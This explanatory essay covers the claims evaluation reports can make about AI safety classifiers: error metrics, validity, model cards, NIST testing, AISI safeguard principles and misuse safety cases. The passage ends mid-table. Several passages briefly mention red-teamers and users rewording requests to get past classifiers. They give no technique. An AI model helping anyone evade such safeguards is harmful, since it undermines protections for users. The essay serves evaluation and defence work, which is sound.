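# What evaluation reports can claim about AI safety classifiers: measured capability and fitness for deployment

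## Safety classifiers and the statements made about them

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or an AI agent's actions for harm and flags whatever scores above a set threshold. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots, image generators and online platforms to add protection beyond the main system's own safety training. The evaluator, who tests the classifier and writes the report, usually runs it on items that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and counts the errors. The deployer, who puts the classifier to use and bears the consequences of its errors, then has to decide how much to rely on the result. People disagree about whether evaluators should report only the score, recommend using the classifier, or formally state that it meets a standard.

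### Inputs, scores and flags

OpenAI's moderation service is a typical case. A developer submits text or an image, and the service returns, according to OpenAI's developer guide, a true-or-false field that marks the item as potentially harmful. For each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, it also returns a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

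The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a message that scores 0.62 for harassment but not one that scores 0.41. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Software that handles many categories also needs a rule for combining them. Mozilla.ai maintains a software library that wraps OpenAI's service, and the library's documentation page, *OpenAI Moderation*, describes a common rule. The library rejects an item if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds the deployer's threshold. Thresholds can also become outdated, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

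The deployer decides what happens after a flag. The software may block the item, hold it for a human reviewer, write it to a log, or prompt action against an account that keeps submitting such material. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A flag can also start a second, slower check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content on biology or self-harm and pass it to a larger model, which reasons about the policy. A false alarm from the small classifiers uses some extra computing time, whereas one in a system that blocks outright leaves a user without an answer.

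Content moderation models like OpenAI's can judge a message or picture on its own. Guard models screen conversations with an AI system, checking both prompts and answers. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It receives a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the conversation. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", then lists any violated categories on a second line. The probability of the first word serves as the score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy that the developer writes and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) pairs two guards, one for prompts and one for responses. Checking responses is useful because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and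 latency*, a comparison that Artificial Analysis made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Detectors of AI-written text classify text by authorship rather than harm. They belong with safety classifiers when a deployer wants to catch machine authorship, as at a university that bans AI-written application essays. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes one such detector, Pangram, which divides a document into segments, gives each a probability, and then produces an overall score and label. Its competitor GPTZero labels documents "AI written", "human" or "mixed" and attaches a confidence level. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero over the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to a master's program. They point out that vendors typically tune these detectors so that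 they rarely flag human writing as AI-written, and that the detectors may therefore miss a good deal of AI text.

### Classifier A and the basic measures

Take an invented classifier, A. An evaluator tests it at one fixed threshold on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
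| Total | 910 | 1,090 | 2,000 |

Five common measures follow from these counts:

- Detection rate (also recall, or true positive rate), the share of harmful items that A flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- False alarm rate (false positive rate), the share of harmless items that A flags: 10 / 1,000 = 1%. Some reports give the complement, specificity, which is 99%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 900 / 910 = 98.9%.
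- Accuracy, the share of all items that A gets right: (900 + 990) / 2,000 = 94.5%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate: 2 × 0.989 × 0.900 / (0.989 + 0.900) = 0.942.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate each use a single row of the table, so they stay the same if the evaluator changes the mix of harmful and harmless items. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both rows, so they depend on the half-and-half mix the evaluator chose, and precision falls steeply when harm is rare. F1 also leaves out the 990 harmless items that A correctly let through. Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity next to F1 because F1 does not show where the errors come from. Once the items are labelled, calculating these metrics takes little work, and software such as OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* can compute precision, recall and F1 from a labelled file.

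The pair of 90% and 1% is A's operating point at one threshold. *ExpGuard* (2026), which tested guard models on financial, medical and legal content, shows how much a real classifier's rates can change with the threshold. Aegis-Guard-D caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts at a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate, and 75.4% at one that gave a 5% false alarm rate. Readers can therefore learn very little from a detection rate quoted without its false alarm rate.

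The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots all the operating points, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The bottom left corner corresponds to a threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing, and the top right corner to one so low that it flags everything. Random guessing produces the diagonal between them. A good classifier's curve rises steeply along the left edge.

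The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers how likely it was that an AI had written each essay, and used GPTZero's verdicts in place of the true answers. The officers reached an AUC of 0.70. Given one essay that GPTZero labeled AI-written and one it labeled human-written, they would rate the first as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time.

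A's table fixes only one point on the curve, so it limits the AUC but does not determine it. The detection rate never falls as the threshold comes down, so the curve stays at 90% or above to the right of the 1% mark, and the area is at least 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. The curve cannot rise above 90% to the left of that mark or above 100% to the right, so the area is at most 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.999. Classifiers with AUCs across that range could share A's table. An AUC, in turn, does not determine how a classifier behaves at a 1% false alarm rate, and much of the area lies at false alarm rates that no operator would accept.

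One classifier can be better than another at ranking but worse at flagging. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard Qwen3Guard had the best average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, a measure related to AUC but based on a plot of precision against detection rate). At a fixed threshold, however, it had a lower F1 on two sets of prompts than LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces.

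### Three statements about classifier A

An evaluator might write any of the following statements based on the table. Each row below lists what a reader has to accept in addition to what the row above requires.

| Statement | Kind | Premises it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "A caught 90% of these harmful items at a 1% false alarm rate." | Capability characterisation | The labels are right under a stated policy. The evaluator ran a stated version of A at a stated threshold and counted correctly. |
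| "This operator should use A." | Deployment recommendation | The test items resemble the operator's live traffic. The labels match what the operator wants to stop. The operator knows roughly how common harm is. The harm that A stops outweighs the cost of running it and of its false alarms, given what follows a flag. No affordable alternative does better. |
| "A meets standard S." | Certification | S exists in published form and sets requirements that evidence can satisfy. A's evidence satisfies each of them. The body that says so has the authority to. The product in use is still the version tested. |

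OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is an example of a capability characterisation. It gives an AUPRC for each category, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. It states that the evaluations used the datasets available on September 26, 2024, and do not cover more recent datasets or models.

Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. A difference in threshold policy alone can change how classifiers rank. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores it in a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The largest version's F1 on the ToxicChat test set was 68.9 in strict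 mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test set. Using either mode throughout, the published scores average about 86, just below the 87.0 of a rival classifier, PolyGuard. The report discloses this choice in a note to its table, but an operator has to pick one mode before knowing which will suit the traffic.

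The phrase "these items" limits the statement about A to the items tested. If the evaluator instead writes that A catches 90% of such items, they need a random sample and a margin of error to support the claim. For 1,000 items of each kind, the 95% interval is roughly 88% to 92% for the detection rate and about 0.5% to 1.8% for the false alarm rate, so the true false alarm rate could be nearly double the one in the table.

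Recommendations about using a classifier depend on more than its scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends the models for classifying content against a policy that the developer supplies, and advises against using them to chat with end users. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat. It also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, and that the models can be slow and costly to run. Whether 79.3% is good enough depends on where the classifier is used. Artificial Analysis suggests that a social platform can tolerate a few missed cases, while a single miss may be unacceptable in a clinical tool. The same scores could therefore support recommending a classifier for the platform but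 not for the clinical tool.

Certifying a classifier takes an authorised body and a published standard as well as a test score. Artificial Analysis finds "no common standard" for evaluating guard models. Under certification, the people who write the standard, rather than each operator, weigh the trade-offs, and they do so once for a whole class of users. An operator with unusual traffic could therefore buy a certified classifier that doesn't suit its needs.

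### Construct validity and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl formalised the idea for mental testing, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. Suppose that all of A's harmful test items contain violent or obscene words and none of the harmless ones do. A could then get its 90% and 1% by detecting those words, and the test would have measured only that ability. The public test set XSTest addresses this weakness with 250 safe prompts that contain words often associated with unsafe requests, alongside 200 unsafe prompts.

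Labels raise the same problem. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. That flag is an error if "harmful" means dangerous help but not if it means a dangerous topic, and the test's labels have to use one definition or the other. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence an evaluator can offer that a test is valid: it covers the whole concept and not only the part that is easy to measure, its scores track an outside criterion, and they agree with related measures but are independent of unrelated ones.

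A test result has external validity if it holds outside the test conditions. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) considers external validity particularly hard to establish for AI systems, because contexts vary and a laboratory finding may not hold in a new domain. Construct validity and external validity do not imply each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that good construct validity does not justify generalising to other contexts, and asks that any claim that does generalise name the populations, tasks, time frames and settings it covers.

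Pangram's results show why reports have to name the setting in which a classifier was tested. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that version 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents, with a false alarm rate of 0.00%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), version 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, which also suggests very few false alarms. However, it caught only 70.8% of the machine-written texts in a non-English test. The versions differ slightly, so language may not account for the whole gap, but an operator with non-English traffic would be unwise to expect a 96.7% detection rate.

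Construct validity and external validity are sometimes hard to tell apart. Inan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.945 for Llama Guard on prompts from their own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, which consists of messages from real users. Some of the drop may reflect weaker performance on a new kind of data, which is a matter of external validity. But the two sets also define harm differently, which is a matter of construct validity, and AUPRC depends on the share of harmful items, which is about half in Meta's data and roughly 7% in ToxicChat's test set. The two scores alone cannot show how much each cause contributes to the drop.

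There are four views on how far an evaluation report should go. The first is that the evaluator should publish measured performance and leave the decision to the deployer, who alone knows the traffic and the consequences of errors. The second is that a score without a conclusion is of little use to most readers, so the report should also argue for or against deployment. The third is that an authorised body should certify products by testing them against a published standard, so that buyers need not weigh the evidence themselves. The fourth and most sceptical view, put sharply in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), is that many benchmarks lack evidence of construct validity and so cannot yet support even a claim about capability.

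## The view that reports should measure and leave the decision to the deployer

An evaluator who holds this view would publish classifier A's detection rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 1%, describe the test closely enough for others to judge it, and say nothing about whether anyone should use A. The main argument for this view is that the evaluator lacks the facts needed to recommend for or against using A. Whether A is worth using depends on the deployer's traffic, its policy, how much each kind of error would harm it, and which other safeguards it has, and an outside evaluator usually has to guess at all four.

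### What the evaluator does not know

Error rates can differ widely between populations, even when the software and the threshold stay the same. Some of the most thorough measurements of this come from face recognition. A face recognition algorithm scores how alike two faces are and declares a match above a threshold, so it can make the same two kinds of error as a safety classifier, in this case false matches and missed matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rate of false matches often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Which groups had more missed matches depended on the kind of photograph. The algorithms missed more matches among Asian and American Indian people than among white and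 African American people on police mugshots, while on lower-quality border photographs they generally missed more among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

An evaluator can publish a rate for every group and type of image, but only deployers know which of these their system will process. Grother and colleagues therefore expect system owners to "know their algorithm" and advise them to measure it on their own operational images. The factor of 100 can't be assumed to hold for text classifiers, but Pangram's low detection rate on non-English text suggests that they have a similar problem.

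The deployer's policy determines which outputs count as errors. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents that operate a smartphone at risky moments, such as a payment screen, and classed each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. For 200 of these moments, they then classed the same stored actions under a second policy. The strict policy required the agent to ask the user whenever it might need further permission. The looser one let it go ahead if the user's instruction already gave enough authority. Under the strict policy, 62.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions were safe and 7.5% were unsafe. Under the looser one, 36.0% were safe and 34.0% were unsafe, presumably because asking for permission that the user had already given now counted as a mistake.

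The consequences of an error also depend on the use. Grother and colleagues explain that in a system that controls entry to a building, a missed match inconveniences a legitimate user and a false match lets an intruder in. In a system that searches for people previously deported, a missed match is the security problem and a false match flags an innocent visitor. If intruders almost never try to enter the building, only the rate of missed matches matters there.

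The people who use a system and the people it is used on can also disagree about which errors are worse. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of surveillance, where the watchers may want few missed detections and the people being watched may want few false alarms. An evaluator who recommends such a system favors one group's preference over the other's, and more testing wouldn't show which preference was right.

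A's value to a deployer depends on the deployer's other safeguards. Suppose a deployer already runs a filter that catches 850 of the 1,000 harmful items in A's test. A catches 900. If those 900 include everything the filter catches, adding A catches 50 more items. If they include all 150 items that the filter misses, adding A catches 150 more. The evaluator's table is consistent with both cases, so the benefit of adding A could vary threefold depending on a filter the evaluator has never seen.

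When a person reviews the results, the outcome also depends on how well that person tells faces apart. Some investigators set a face recognition threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to check. The false alarm rate is then 100%, because even a search for someone who is not in the database returns candidates. Grother and colleagues do not cover reviewers' accuracy in their report.

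A recommendation also goes out of date sooner than a measurement. The finding that a given version of A caught 900 of these 1,000 items will remain true, but advice to use A may become wrong as soon as the deployer's traffic changes or a better classifier appears.

### Where the view comes from

Model cards are the closest thing the field has to a standard format for this kind of report. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page record of how it performs, which they compared to the datasheets that electronics manufacturers publish for components. A card gives error rates for relevant groups and conditions, describes the test data, and lists intended and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the list of out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. One of their examples is a warning against using a model on texts shorter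 than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for Perspective API, a safety classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The card lists supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments as intended uses, and fully automated moderation as a use to avoid. The classifier was tested on artificial sentences containing different identity terms. The first version performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did considerably better. According to the card, the artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

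Model cards do not keep strictly to measurement. The warning against automated moderation is a negative deployment recommendation, and the format has a field called "Caveats and Recommendations". However, there is a good reason to treat negative advice differently. A developer can rule out a use after finding one serious fault that would affect every operator. To recommend a use, the developer would need to know that nothing in a particular operator's traffic, policy or other safeguards makes the classifier a bad choice. An evaluator who believes the decision belongs to the deployer can therefore still write "not for fully automated moderation" if the results support it.

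Model cards also depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, and suggested outside audits as one way to supplement them.

NIST's face recognition tests remove some of that dependence, because an outside body runs them. The programme began in 2000, according to GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), NIST publishes all the results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't hide a bad score by pulling out.

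The same agreement lets developers use their results as they like if they add a sentence saying that the results "do not constitute an endorsement" by NIST. NIST sets the same condition in another of its biometric tests. The notice at the front of the 2019 report also states that a product's inclusion does not mean it is necessarily the best available for the purpose. Vendors do advertise their scores. In August, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its "top performance".

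NIST has since divided the programme into one set of tests for verifying identity and another for analysing images, and runs both continuously, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated in 2025). A single recommendation would be hard to write because an algorithm's ranking can change with the type of image. In March 2026 an algorithm from ROC had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches on pairs of mugshots, but it ranked 14th in a category with faces turned at least 45 degrees from the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A police force with good mugshots and a border agency with poor camera angles could reasonably choose different products.

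An evaluation can test for a particular use and still leave the decision to the deployer. In a separate study, NIST looked at how travellers are checked as they leave the United States, where a match can replace the boarding pass and record the departure. It ran recent algorithms on real entry and exit photographs to estimate their accuracy. The evaluators learned about the use and designed the test around it, and the airlines and border authorities could still make their own decisions.

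NIST's 2019 test photographs came from operational government systems, including visa applications and border crossings, so they closely resembled the photographs some deployers process. Most evaluators of safety classifiers lack such data, and those who take harmful prompts from public test sets have much weaker grounds for expecting deployers to find their results useful.

Buyers can also turn a measurement into a pass mark. Many public and private contracts treat a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" or require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. These buyers are making their own decisions, as the view intends, but they may require a NIST test without comparing its results with their own traffic and costs.

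### Current practice

Recent guidance and test programmes mostly keep measurement separate from advice, though not always on principle. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's guidance, AI 800-2, and covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests of language models, but excludes the interpretation of results.

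The document also excludes safeguard testing, in which testers deliberately try to get past a system's protections, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it may cover the excluded kinds of testing later. An evaluator of a safety classifier will therefore find general advice on uncertainty and record-keeping, but little on how to test a classifier against people trying to evade it. The Network does not argue that evaluators should leave interpretation to others. Its document shows that measurement can be a separate job, but not that reports should end there.

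NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in the same month. The programme tests models on data that NIST does not release, so that developers cannot train on the answers. In its overview and road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that gives the dataset, task, metric, scores and a measure of uncertainty for each model. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover controlling quantum devices, checking genetic variants and recognising public safety events in images. None tests a safety classifier, though the public safety task comes close, since it also requires a model to pick out events that call for a response.

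NIST states in its *FAQs* on the programme that it "does not approve, recommend, or endorse" any product. It also tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, although it hopes that some generalisation will become possible after many more tests.

The programme also partly addresses the problem that evaluators don't know a deployer's traffic. An organisation can submit its own dataset and task, and NIST will measure leading models on them and return the results without advising on what to do with them. Few deployers will be able to do this soon, because NIST plans to accept a "very limited number" of additional tests in the first phase and will choose early data providers partly by how easily their tests fit into the programme.

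Tang and colleagues present their phone-agent benchmark as "a diagnostic evaluation tool rather than a certification of deployment safety". Their reasons match the argument for this view, since they note that safe use also depends on the product's safeguards, on monitoring while the agent runs, and on what the operator allows the agent to do. Their results show that a report can be useful to a deployer without recommending a decision. The agent AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but that figure combines the 19.0% in which it chose the safe action with the 71.5% in which it did nothing useful. A deployer who saw only the 90.5% might mistake incompetence for caution and be unprepared if a more capable version acted unsafely.

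OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard also consists mainly of measurements. Besides the F1 scores of around 80% on public test sets, it gives results for a harder internal test, in which the model received several policies at once and had to match the reference labels for all of them. The larger model did this for 46.3% of items and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for a classifier that OpenAI uses internally. The F1 scores and the internal test results aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but the internal test results are more relevant to a deployer who plans to apply several policies at once.

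For more complex risks, OpenAI suggests that a deployer may do better to train a dedicated classifier, and leaves each deployer to decide whether the gain is worth the effort of labelling data. OpenAI advises against using its models as chatbots, but most of the report's tables cover chat performance because anyone can download the models and use them that way.

### Whether a measurement already assumes a use

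Critics can reply that no measurement is neutral, because the evaluator has to choose a dataset, a metric and a threshold, and each choice suits some uses better than others. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows". The guidance gives the example of a hiring tool, where one business may want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates and another may want high precision to filter out weak ones. Critics can argue that if the evaluator has to imagine a use in order to test anything, the report already contains a hidden recommendation, and the evaluator would do better to argue for it openly.

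Some metrics make the assumption explicit. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST scores its public safety task with a detection cost function. Such functions usually add up weighted misses and false alarms, so someone has to decide how bad each error is before the first model runs. The table below applies this weighting to classifier A's test result and to an invented second result at a lower threshold.

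| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if each error costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10 | 110 | 150 |
| Lower | 40 | 40 | 80 | 240 |

The lower threshold is better if misses and false alarms are equally harmful, and the original is better if false alarms are sufficiently more harmful. An evaluator who publishes only totals that weight the two errors equally is in effect advising every deployer to lower the threshold, because deployers cannot recover the separate counts from a total of 110. Publishing the misses and false alarms at both thresholds avoids this by letting each deployer apply its own weights.

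Defenders of the view can therefore answer much of the objection with fuller reporting. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state which threshold they used and why, list all the error rates, and ideally provide a slider that shows results at other thresholds. Their sample card for a smile detector reports results at a threshold of 0.5 and explains that all four error rates fall between 0.04 and 0.14 at that threshold. NIST publishes whole curves, such as those for mugshots in its *Annex 12* (2019). Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, told GCN that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage.

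Curves can also mislead if the evaluator draws them separately for each group, because most operators set one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that fix the false alarm rate and then compare missed matches, since this amounts to giving each group its own threshold and hides large differences in false alarms. They ask for both error rates for each group at the same threshold.

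Disclosure works less well for the choice of policy. If the evaluator releases the classifier's output for every item, a deployer can relabel the items under its own policy and recalculate the scores, much as Tang and colleagues did with their stored actions. But when they ran the agents again with the looser policy in the instructions, Gemini's rate of unsafe actions was 15.0%, compared with 34.0% from relabelling, and its rate of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5%. Relabelling may be similarly unreliable for classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which read the deployer's policy before they judge anything, so a deployer with a different policy needs a new test.

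The choice of dataset is the hardest problem to fix. An evaluator can describe exactly which items the test contained, but a deployer can't learn from that description how A performs on untested items. The critics are right that the dataset favours deployers whose traffic resembles it. But a recommendation wouldn't help other deployers, because the evaluator would have no results for their traffic.

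Fuller reporting also gives the deployer more work. NIST's 2019 report came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, and Grother and colleagues suggest that system owners might employ a testing laboratory to measure their own systems. A border agency can afford a laboratory, but a small company choosing a moderation filter may have no labelled traffic, no estimate of the harm the filter's errors would cause and nobody on staff who can read an error curve. The company knows its own business better than the evaluator does, but it may still be worse at using the evidence to decide whether to deploy the filter.

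## The view that reports should argue through to a deployment decision

The main reason to want reports that argue through to a deployment decision is that readers will draw a conclusion from the scores anyway, and a written argument is easier to check than an unstated one. For example, a small company that can't interpret an error curve still has to choose a moderation filter, and it may well buy classifier A after reading A's scores. That decision rests on unwritten assumptions about the company's traffic, policy and tolerance for false alarms, so nobody can point out if one of them is false.

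The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, describes the same gap in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Developers can measure how well their safeguards work, but they also need to know which metric matters and what score is good enough for a given level of risk.

The objection that evaluators know too little about the deployer is much weaker when the same organisation tests and deploys the classifier, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with the classifiers on their own chatbots. Such an organisation has the relevant facts or can get them, and it has to decide whether to deploy anyway. An outside evaluator can still write a conditional argument, for example that classifier A is adequate for an English-language forum whose moderators can review 500 flags a day. Each operator can then check whether its own forum meets those conditions.

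### The AI Security Institute's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) is a guide for developers who need to show that their safeguards against misuse work. These safeguards include classifiers, but also measures such as training a model to refuse. The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also say which kinds of attacker it has in mind.
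2. List the safeguards. Some stop people who already have access from getting harmful output, some keep such people off the system, and some keep the other protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence. The developer can hire people to try to defeat the safeguards (red-teaming), run the safeguards on existing datasets, or automate the attempts to defeat them. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
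4. Plan regular retests, because people will find new ways around the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI suggests sending this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

Classifier A's table reports a test on a fixed dataset, so it would count as one piece of evidence under step 3. It can't show how well A performs against someone who rewords a request after every refusal. AISI released a template of questions with the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, but lets the developer set the requirement in step 1, including by taking it from the developer's own policies. A developer could therefore complete all five steps and prove only that it meets an undemanding requirement.

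### From red-teaming results to an estimate of risk

The justification in step 5 can take the form of a safety case, a term from older safety-critical industries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it, following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The writer starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each.

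Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. Its AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore trains it to refuse, screens requests and answers with classifiers, verifies users' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of weaknesses and updates its models daily. The top claim is that the assistant, with these safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. It depends on three others:

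- The assistant could raise risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If trained experts could also gain enough from the assistant to raise the risk above T, the first claim would be false, and the argument would fail even with good results against novices.

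Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester succeeds with and how much time the safeguards add. When it would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds a time penalty, which it estimates in a separate test. It doesn't actually ban accounts because constant bans would interrupt the search and make the results erratic.

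An "uplift model" then turns these times into risk. In simplified form:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The chance of success rises with the time a person invests, so the average chance depends on how long people keep trying. In the model, safeguards add a delay. If a person needs 30 days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add 20 days, that person now needs 50 days, and some people will give up before then. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the expected harm with no assistant, and compares the difference with T. As an invented example, if people make 10 attempts a year and the average chance of success is 1.5% with the assistant and 1% without it, the assistant adds 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 successes a year.

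The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any problem within a month of a forecast that the risk will exceed T. Clymer and colleagues checked this promise with a simulation in which someone discovers a way past all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach T, so one month was fast enough. They acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that the developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that people can cause quickly.

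The uplift model makes six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". For example, it treats attempts as independent and assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Many of the lowest-level claims also rest on what Clymer and colleagues list simply as "expert assessment", including the claim that the test requests represent what real users would ask. These are serious weaknesses, but the argument is explicit, so readers can find them and ask who the experts were and how they reached their view. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right when the estimate is far below T, but when it is close to T, a different expert's guess could reverse the decision.

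### A safety case for classifier A

A smaller deployer can use the same structure. Suppose a company uses A to block harmful answers from its homework chatbot before pupils see them. Its top claim is that pupils will see no more than 40 harmful answers a month. The company believes the chatbot writes at most 200 harmful answers a month and that A catches at least 85% of them, so at most 200 × 0.15 = 30 should get through.

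| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition of harm covers what could hurt pupils. | Teachers and child-safety specialists have reviewed it. | The reviewers can foresee the main harms. | Parents report a kind of harm that the definition omits. |
| The chatbot writes at most 200 harmful answers a month. | Staff have labelled a large random sample of its answers. | Pupils' use of the chatbot stays much the same. | An update to the chatbot raises the number to 300. |
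| A catches at least 85% of them. | A caught 90% in the original test and did nearly as well on the chatbot's own answers, including answers to testers who tried to get around it. | The testers try as hard as the pupils do. | A catches only 79% of a new sample. |
| A stays in use, and staff fix any fault within a week. | Logs show that A screened every answer, and staff have rehearsed a failure. | Staff notice when A fails. | The vendor changes A, or the logs have a gap. |

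The top claim would no longer hold if either of the two numerical failures occurred. If the chatbot wrote 300 harmful answers, 45 could get through, and if A caught only 79% of 200 harmful answers, 42 would get through. The evaluator's original test supports part of one row, and the company has to find the rest of the evidence itself.

Even a sound safety case doesn't settle whether to deploy A. A filter that blocked every answer would satisfy the top claim but make the chatbot useless. If the chatbot also writes 100,000 harmless answers a month, a 1% false alarm rate means that A blocks 1,000 of them, and the company has to argue separately that this is acceptable. Likewise, the top claim in Clymer and colleagues' example covers the harm that the assistant adds but not the inconvenience to legitimate users.

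### The Bloom health coach

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) makes a much shorter argument of this kind about a real filter. The filter is part of a phone app, also called Bloom and first described in a preprint in October 2025, with a chatbot that coaches people to exercise more. Careless coaching could encourage someone to train through an injury or reinforce an eating disorder. After interviewing four specialists, the researchers defined five categories of harm and wrote a classifier for each. Each classifier is a language model given instructions and examples. If any classifier flags a message, a language model with a separate prompt rewrites it before the user sees it. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary rewrite, but the user still gets an answer.

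The researchers tuned the filter on 400 examples of their own. Because this could make the filter look better than it was, they asked ten outside researchers to write ten test examples each, half of them harmful. After reviewing the 100 examples, they decided that the outside researchers had wrongly labelled 7 as safe, and they published results for both the original and the corrected labels. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published figures.

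| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
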